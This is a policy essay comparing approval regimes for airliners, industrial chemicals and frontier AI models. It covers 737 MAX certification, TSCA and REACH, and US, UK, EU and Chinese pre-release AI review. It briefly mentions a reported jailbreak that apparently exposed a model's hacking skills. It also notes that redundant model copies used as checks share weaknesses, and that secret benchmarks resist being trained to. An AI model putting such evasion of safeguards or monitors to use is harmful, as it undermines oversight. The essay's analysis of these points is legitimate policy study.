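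Mechanics and pilots everywhere make mistakes, and certification is supposed to produce aircraft that can survive them. This applies even to the airlines that some people blamed. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented its repair of the sensor.

The House committee's report accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it was meant to oversee. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other investigations support much of the report. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was re-examining the MAX after the crashes.

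The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough. These findings are in some ways more troubling than evidence of rule-breaking, because enforcing that process better would not have solved the problem.

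### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it, and companies may not interfere with their work. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical features. Congress kept delegation but tried to fix the specific weaknesses that had allowed MCAS to be approved. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on new versions of old designs.

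The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In January 2024 a panel came off a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From that September, Boeing and the agency took alternate weeks issuing certificates for some aircraft, which the FAA (2025) called "limited delegation".

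After eight months the FAA and Boeing had made comparable findings about production quality, and the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment. It was also unusual, since regulators rarely compare a delegate's results with their own before extending its powers. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing their results, and the experiment tested whether each aircraft matched an approved design, whereas the flaw in the MAX was in the design itself.

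The FAA has kept more of the work of certifying designs. It approved the MAX-7, a smaller version, in August 2026 after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It approved the larger MAX 10 in October, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) reported that Boeing had 1,555 orders for that model from more than 30 customers, which gives some idea of how many deliveries a long review can hold up.

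### A separate investigator

The NTSB investigates air crashes, so the FAA is not left to judge its own work in approving the aircraft. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s. The board finds causes and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules, so it has no regulations to defend. After a battery fire on a 787 in Boston in 2013, it criticised the FAA as well as Boeing, because certification had missed the design flaw. In 2019 it examined the assumptions about pilots used in the MAX's safety assessments.

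However, the regulator can take years to act on investigators' recommendations. The improvements that the FAA required before approving the MAX-7 in 2026 included some that the NTSB had recommended. Investigators are also less independent in some countries. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. Ethiopia's investigators belonged to its transport ministry, and the government owned the airline.

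### Accepting another country's certificate

Airliners cross borders, and repeating the whole certification in every country would be wasteful. Under a 1944 treaty, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet minimum international standards. Agreements between authorities also let an importing country accept much of the original regulator's work on a design and review only selected parts. Small states can benefit from an examination they could not afford to carry out themselves.

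Regulators that rely on the FAA's findings also inherit its mistakes. In 2013 Boeing's employees agreed that their presentation to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) should also describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. A second regulator that relies on the first one's findings and hears the same account from the manufacturer is a much weaker check than it appears.

Other authorities grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA, the regulator that had certified it. EASA then required its own design review and test flights, and allowed the aircraft back into European service in January 2021, two months after the FAA had cleared it. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. Foreign authorities still recognize FAA certification, but they now examine American designs more closely.

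### What aviation has that AI lacks

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is among those who want AI regulation modelled on aviation, but parts of the aviation system depend on conditions that AI does not meet. A type certificate covers a fixed set of drawings and specifications, and the maker needs approval for significant changes. AI models have no such fixed design, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

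Aircraft engineers also know most of the ways a sensor or pump can fail, and roughly how often. Nobody knows this about a frontier model. Redundancy is also less useful, because a prompt that defeats one copy of a model will often defeat an identical copy checking it. MCAS suggests that aviation's methods already had trouble with much simpler software, since its code worked as designed but acted on a faulty sensor reading.

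Aviation regulators can also learn from a large operating record. US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death, though the House committee thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. An AI model gives regulators less experience to learn from, because developers often replace it within months and its successor may have abilities that the old one never had.

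A separate investigator, a duty to disclose worrying test results, and tests agreed in advance don't depend on any of these conditions. Neither does delegation, which would tempt any AI agency short of engineers. If such an agency let developers' employees make findings for it, it would at least need to decide for itself which features of a model were new, because Boeing's description of MCAS strongly influenced how closely the FAA examined it.

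## Chemicals: who must prove safety, and what happens if the reviewer is silent

A new drug or airliner cannot be used until an authority approves it, but most industrial chemicals on sale today reached the market without such approval. For forty years, American law let a company start making a new chemical if the regulator had not objected within 90 days. European law still lets companies sell most chemicals once they have filed the required data. Regulators handle far more chemicals than airliners and spend much less time on each, so it matters a great deal who has to prove what, and what happens if the review period ends without a decision.

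### Ninety days to object

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making or importing a new industrial chemical, such as a solvent or flame retardant. The notice described the chemical, its intended uses and the likely exposure of workers. The company had to submit safety data it already had, but it did not have to run tests. The EPA could extend the review, ask for more information or restrict the chemical. If it did nothing, the company could begin production.

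Michal Freedhoff, who led the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified that the agency formally assessed only about 20% of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 (*Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, 2026). Some of the other 80% looked harmless after a quick check. For others, the 90-day review period ran out before the EPA knew enough to be sure they were safe. Freedhoff does not say how many fell into each group, so the 80% figure does not show how often the review failed.

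The law also gave companies a reason not to look for problems. Before the EPA could order tests, it generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people would come into contact with it, and this was hard to show without test results.

### Asbestos and the chemicals already on sale

About 62,000 substances already in use were exempt from the notice requirement. The EPA could still restrict them, but it had to prove an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with it.

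The EPA could not sustain a broad ban even on asbestos, which causes lung cancer. In 1989, after about ten years of work, it issued a rule phasing out almost all asbestos products. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of it in 1991. The judges ruled that the EPA had not properly compared a ban with milder measures, or weighed the costs and the hazards of substitutes, though they did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous. The agency made almost no further use of this power for the next quarter of a century.

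Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016 and ordered the EPA to work through existing chemicals on a schedule. The agency still has to make the case against each one. By March 2026 it had 40 under some form of review and had missed legal deadlines on 35 of them, according to Freedhoff. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent whose fumes have killed workers, along with the finding of risk behind it. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the Act requires "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts usually apply to federal agencies, and that the judges found the EPA's analysis fell short of it. Bergeson's law firm advises chemical companies, but the outcome is not in doubt. The solvent is back under review, and the EPA has to make much of its case again.

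### The 2016 reform and the queue it created

Under the 2016 amendments, which passed with support from both parties, a company can no longer go ahead just because the EPA has not responded. The EPA must make a formal finding on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can go ahead. If the chemical may present such a risk, or the EPA has too little information to tell, the agency must impose restrictions. Congress kept the 90-day deadline. If the EPA misses it, the company gets its fee back but still has to wait for the finding.

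Freedhoff, who worked on the law as a congressional aide, recalls that the EPA told Congress the changes would only put existing practice into law. Staff who ran the programme later said they were shocked when they read the final text. They had been formally assessing one new chemical in five and now had to assess all of them. Early in the Biden administration, Freedhoff told Congress that the programme had about half the resources it needed.

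Reviews that should have taken three months sometimes took years. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who now represents companies, told senators that one client went into liquidation before the agency finished its review. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler*, says the EPA usually received at least 600 notices a year before 2016, but only 437 in fiscal year 2017 and 156 in 2025. Companies reported starting to make or import 364 new chemicals in 2015, and 42 in 2025.

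That is a fall of 88% in ten years, and the reform very probably caused some of it. But the EPA also raised its fees steeply over the period, and many of its experienced staff left in 2025. Engler does not compare the United States with another country, as Grabowski and colleagues did with Britain for medicines, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the new rule caused.

Engler and Freedhoff disagree about why reviews take so long. Freedhoff mainly blames a lack of money and staff. Engler argues that the number of decisions barely changed after the budget rose in 2023, but the table in the same testimony gives more support to Freedhoff's view. The EPA decided 96 cases in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 144 in 2024, then 89 in 2025, when staff were leaving. At a January 2026 House hearing, a critic of the reform proposals said many delays arose because the EPA was waiting for information from manufacturers,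 according to Bergeson & Campbell. Engler says that even well-documented submissions are delayed.

Engler's complaint about the legal standard is more persuasive. Unless a chemical poses a low hazard to both health and the environment, the EPA concludes that it "may present" a risk, and the law then requires the agency to restrict it. About 85% of the EPA's decisions from 2016 to early 2026 imposed restrictions. The agency restricted one biodegradable laundry ingredient even though it found no risk under worst-case assumptions. Its reason was that somebody might one day release enough to harm aquatic life. Engler calculated that this would have required one processing site to use seven times the ingredient's annual production.

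An advocate chose this example, but the incentives it points to are real. Customers tend to avoid restricted chemicals because a gap in their records can bring a fine of nearly $50,000 a day. They can keep buying an older, unrestricted chemical even if it is more toxic. Engler adds that companies avoid extra testing because good results rarely spare them a restriction, so a reform intended partly to produce more safety data has given some companies a new reason not to collect it.

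### The argument in Congress

Republicans in both chambers drafted changes in early 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would allow the EPA to find that a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk only if it is "more likely than not" that the risk will occur. Reviewers would look only at the uses the company had named, according to IHMM's summary of the draft, *TSCA Modernization Legislation* (2026). This restriction would deal with Engler's laundry ingredient, but it would also let a company's description of its product set the limits of the review, which is uncomfortably close to what happened with Boeing and MCAS.

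The Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals. Its sponsors argue in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *TSCA discussion draft one pager* that an uncertain and costly process discourages companies from developing new chemicals. The draft leaves the length of different kinds of review blank, and Freedhoff could not tell from the text whether a chemical could go on sale if the EPA ran out of time. If it could, the draft would restore the rule that Congress abolished in 2016. The draft would also let some chemicals skip review because they are "equivalent" to ones already on the official list. Most chemicals on that list got there through the 1976 exemption, without any safety review.

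Environmental groups called the Senate draft "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the Act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The same month, two campaign groups sued the EPA over its approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026). An agency in this position can expect complaints about slow reviews and lawsuits over completed ones.

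With elections approaching, Congress postponed the changes and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but will probably not change the substance of the law. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so the requirement that the EPA make a finding on each new chemical looks fairly safe for now.

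### No data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in 2007. Its basic rule is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit a dossier on its properties. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* notes that industry is also responsible for managing the risks.

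The duties grow with volume. At one tonne, the company provides basic information and the results of fairly simple tests. At ten tonnes, it must also assess how people and the environment might be exposed to the substance and how to protect them. The 100- and 1,000-tonne thresholds add longer and more expensive studies, including animal tests of effects on reproduction. Companies registering the same substance normally share data, which saves money and reduces animal testing.

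REACH exempted chemicals already on sale only temporarily. Companies had to register the highest-volume substances and some of the most hazardous ones by 2010, and the rest in stages up to 2018. This took a great deal of work, but it eventually ended the advantage that old chemicals had over new ones.

The agency first checks only that a dossier is complete, so registration is not approval. If the company hears nothing within three weeks, it can start production. The agency examines the quality of the data in only a fraction of dossiers. The EU originally required it to check at least 5%, and raised the minimum to 20% after it became clear how many were deficient. In the late 2010s the agency found important safety information missing from roughly seven in ten of the dossiers it checked. It had picked ones that looked likely to have gaps, so the share among all dossiers was probably lower.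 A company that fails a check usually gets time to supply the missing data and can keep selling the chemical meanwhile.

For the most worrying chemicals, REACH has two stronger tools. Under authorisation, the EU puts a substance on a list and sets a date after which nobody may use it without permission. Each applicant must show that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Under restriction, the authorities must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk, and can then ban or limit it for everyone. Authorisation puts the burden of proof on companies, but officials must judge each application individually. In 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”*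 (2025).

That change was to be part of a wider revision, which the Commission had promised since 2020. The Council of the EU says the revision was also meant to improve the dossiers and the checks on imports. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the Commission abandoned the plan, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported. The Commission said this was because businesses and citizens needed predictability. Campaigners blamed lobbying. By their count, in Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*, members of the Commission had met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times. These counts don't establish that lobbying caused the decision.

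The Commission has turned to enforcement instead, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). It can still amend the law's technical annexes, but Lorusso thinks larger reforms, such as registering the polymers used in plastics, are no longer under consideration (*Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, 2026).

### What an AI law could borrow or avoid

These procedures treat an authority's silence differently, and the default does not always follow from who has the burden of proof.

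| Procedure | Who has to make the case | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New US chemical, 1976–2016 | The EPA, if it wants a restriction | Production may begin after 90 days |
| New US chemical since 2016 | The EPA must make a finding either way | The company waits |
| EU registration | The company, with prescribed data | Production may begin after three weeks |
| EU authorisation | The company, for each use | Use may continue if the company applied in time |
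| EU restriction, or US rule on an existing chemical | The authority | The chemical stays on sale |

If a reviewer's silence counts as permission, developers have a reason to send thin or late information. Drafters could discourage this by pausing the review period while a developer owes information. Treating silence as refusal works only if the reviewer has enough staff, and the EPA's experience suggests that Congress may not provide them even when industry asks. Drafters could set different defaults for different releases, since permission by silence is much riskier for an open-weight release than for a model its developer can withdraw.

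The standard of proof matters as much as the deadline. A "more likely than not" test would be nearly useless against catastrophic risk, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of helping someone cause mass casualties would pass.

Exempting models already on the market would probably do less damage than the 1976 exemption did, because chemicals stay in use for decades, while developers often replace the models they run as services within months. But downloaded models can circulate indefinitely, and a developer might present a much more capable model as an update to an exempt one. As with the Senate's "equivalent" chemicals, the new model's similarity to the older one would be reassuring only if somebody had examined the older one.

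Thresholds based on size spare reviewers from handling many trivial cases, but a gram of one chemical may be more dangerous than a tonne of another. REACH also counts tonnes separately for each company, so ten firms could each sell just under a tonne without anyone registering the substance. Freedhoff doubts that lawmakers can foresee every way a small quantity might do harm, and computing-power thresholds for AI have a similar weakness. REACH partly makes up for this because its authorisation and restriction rules also apply below one tonne. An AI law could reserve routine review for the largest models and let the review body call in a smaller one when there is evidence of danger.

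Both chemical systems also rely on data from the seller. European companies knew which tests the law required, and often had established laboratory methods for them, but still filed many deficient dossiers. AI developers have far fewer agreed tests, so a reviewer that only checked whether a file was complete would learn very little. The European Chemicals Agency has many thousands of dossiers, which makes it hard to examine each one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reasonably staffed review body could examine the evidence for every model.

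## How AI models are reviewed before release now

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. China has such a law, though it deals mostly with what chatbots tell the public. American and British officials see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. If officials object to what they find, they have to persuade the company or use a power that legislators created for another purpose.

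| Arrangement | Who reviews | Before or after release | Can the reviewer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | CAISI | Before, if the developer agrees | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The National Security Agency and others, for hacking ability only | Before, if the developer agrees | The order gives no such power |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | After | It can order a company to cut off foreign users |
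| California and New York laws | The developer, which reports to the state | The safety report is due by release | No |
| Britain | AISI | Before, if the developer agrees | No |
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, and then the AI Office | Evaluators before, the AI Office mostly after | Release needs no consent, but the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Yes |
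| Australia, 2024 proposal | The developer, a private assessor or a public body | Before | The proposal left this open |

### Testing by agreement in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US government test their models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory review. CAISI, the government body that does the testing, cannot demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix what it finds. The institute sees no need for such powers. It suggests that developers share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, to give officials time to spot and prepare for threats. This would give the government some warning, as long as the company with the most dangerous model keeps taking part.

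President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel for reviewing models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, set a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company could ask whether a model in development qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

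The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, who would normally get it before the public, so officials might see a model well over a month before its general release. But 30 days is a maximum, and they might have only a single day. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, as Tech Policy Press noted. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump shelved that draft over fears that it would stifle innovation, and the investor David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition once the period was shorter.

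The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order would not apply to a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consultative role through the standards institute that houses CAISI, and puts agencies with less experience of testing models in charge. According to the Brennan Center, one of these agencies, CISA, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The center also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to fill the gap.

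The order also does not explain what happens if the 30 days end before the tests do, or if the testers and the developer disagree. It states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, a developer can release a model even if officials object. It can also do so if they have not responded by the deadline, as companies could with new chemicals in the United States before 2016. An article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights nevertheless argues that the benchmark could support a mandatory system later, since any such system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train models to pass it, but also prevents outside researchers from checking that it measures the right thing.

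### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, ten days after the order and before the new tests were in place, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The directive included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes this as the only way Anthropic could comply, and as what officials had wanted all along. The models became available again on 1 July.

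An official quoted by Axios said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic had not agreed. Officials were apparently worried that a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, might have given anyone access to Fable's hacking skills. Amazon seems to have reported the jailbreak. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

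A serious jailbreak in a model this capable could well justify taking it offline. Transformer accepts that governments probably need the power to block dangerous models, but objects that the department had no agreed threshold or formal test and acted after customers had started to depend on the models. The department also used export-control law, which is a strained fit according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review.

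Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the June directive. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the government did not publish a technical finding that others could examine. The FDA must publish one when it approves a new drug.

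### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks later OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready for general release. It showed the model to the government and, at the government's request, launched it on 26 June only for a small group of partners. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch.

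The request delayed general release by less than two weeks. That is very short compared with drug review, though models also stay in use for much less time than drugs. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that the process is voluntary.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the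 government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes one of them as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. There are good reasons to hide the test questions and the weaknesses that testers find, but it is harder to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result.

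### Whether this is licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It says the administration now sets the standard, decides who gets a model early and tells companies when they may release it to everyone. It also thinks no developer will treat an official request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the treatment of GPT-5.6 that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

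In October, the legal publication Lawfare carried a longer analysis by Adam Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces should not count as separate confirmation. But Transformer and Lee reached similar conclusions in June, before the framework was finished.

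The order explicitly disclaims licensing, which is the first argument against using that term. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. No rule requires developers to submit a model, so a company that released one without asking would not be violating the order.

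"Licensing" seems slightly the wrong word for the American system. Under approval regulation, a product stays off the market by default, and the applicant knows what evidence will change that. In the United States, the default is still release, but the government has shown that it can and sometimes will stop a model, for reasons it need not publish, so companies now have an incentive to ask first. This gives developers less certainty than a licence would, and the public less information. The arrangement also rests on two episodes in the same month, so it could turn out to have been an improvised response to one unusually capable generation of models. The Center for American Progress and the James Madison Institute want very different laws, but both fear that any president could use control over releases to reward friends and punish enemies.

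### California and New York

State laws are public and much more specific, but they let the developer decide whether to release a model. Besides the safety report due at release, California's Act requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Officials may therefore learn something about a model before its release, but they cannot order the company to hold it back.

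New York's legislature came closer to giving the state power to refuse a release. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, but the state could have sued them if they got it wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

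In November 2026 New York announced that its state research centre would test AI models itself instead of relying on companies' own accounts (Shanklin, 2026, *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*). This could make the reporting duties more meaningful even if the centre only tests models already on sale, because a company that knows the state may repeat its tests has a reason to describe the results carefully. To test models before release, the centre would need the developer's agreement or a new legal power.

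Congress could also override these laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a draft federal bill that members of both parties put forward in June 2026 would temporarily replace some state AI laws with a national framework.

### Britain: good testers with no right of entry

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, developers promised it early access to their models. By the following spring, the press had reported that some had not provided it. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was concerned, but the committee could do little more than say so, because the companies had broken no law.

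Ministers have been reluctant to change this. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's job was to gather evidence on the risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). By September, Narayan was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", according to his letter to the chair of the Commons business committee (Narayan, 2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

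The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Most of the committee's members belong to the governing Labour Party, which makes the report harder for ministers to dismiss as opposition politics.

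The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. The state has no legal right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. Developers do not have to prove a model is safe before release or let an independent party verify their claims. There are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight ones. The remaining gaps are weak controls on training and internal use, no duty to report incidents, inadequate liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

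If Britain filled the gaps on access, evidence and the power to stop a release, it would have something close to an approval system. The committee does not present it as one. It recommends a combination of approaches, including targeted legislation, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. It also concedes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law, and that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights.

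In a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. Metreweli wanted this to become a standard requirement and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The proposal included open-weight models. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026).

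Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law on the BBC the next day, saying that dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that a country with few frontier developers cannot slow the technology down, and that companies might withhold their newest models in response to a British law, including models the country needs to defend itself against other people's AI. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that British organisations mostly buy AI from abroad as a subscription or cloud service, so a requirement on suppliers could affect many industries at once.

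Reynolds has a point that Britain has less leverage than the United States. A developer that dislikes the FDA's demands still cannot ignore American patients, but it might well skip Britain for a few months. The argument works best against a law that tries to slow development or makes every release wait for British approval. It is less convincing against a law that lets AISI test the models companies already sell in Britain, because cooperative developers would have to do little more than they do now. Neither kind of law would keep out a model whose weights are on a foreign website.

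The government would prefer an international agreement. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has said that the compact should cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and that Britain could still introduce its own protections before the talks conclude. AISI's access to models depends on the American government as well as on the developers. One of Conner's open questions is whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the most important models, and Britain would have no say in the decision.

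### The European Union: duties first, powers since August

The EU has the most developed law of the three. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gives models already on the market by then until August 2027 to comply, so like REACH it exempts older products only temporarily.

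The EU AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. The requirement for outside review comes from a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to test the model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company has genuinely searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

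Both exceptions are understandable because few organisations can do this work, but they could cover many releases. As with "equivalent" chemicals in the United States, much depends on who decides that two models are similar enough, and under the code the developer is the first to argue that they are.

By the time they release a model, signatories also send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer can release a frontier model the same day it sends the report, without waiting for a reply, whereas even REACH makes a company wait three weeks after registering a chemical.

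The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or have independent experts evaluate. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, the maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation by a company with $500 million in revenue is 0.2% of that revenue.

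These powers are stronger than what CAISI and AISI have, because a company cannot end the review by withdrawing its cooperation. They are more like the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale than its power over new ones, so they are of little use against an open-weight model after its release. The Act does not require consent before release for those models either.

The EU also offers a partial test of Reynolds's warning. The large American developers still sell their models there despite the duties, the fines and the possibility of withdrawal. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, and it has not required developers to wait for permission before releasing a model.

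### China: approval, mainly of content

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. Before launching one to the public, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, and officials can question the model themselves. Although the law calls this process filing, it is a form of approval, because the service cannot properly launch until the regulator accepts the filing.

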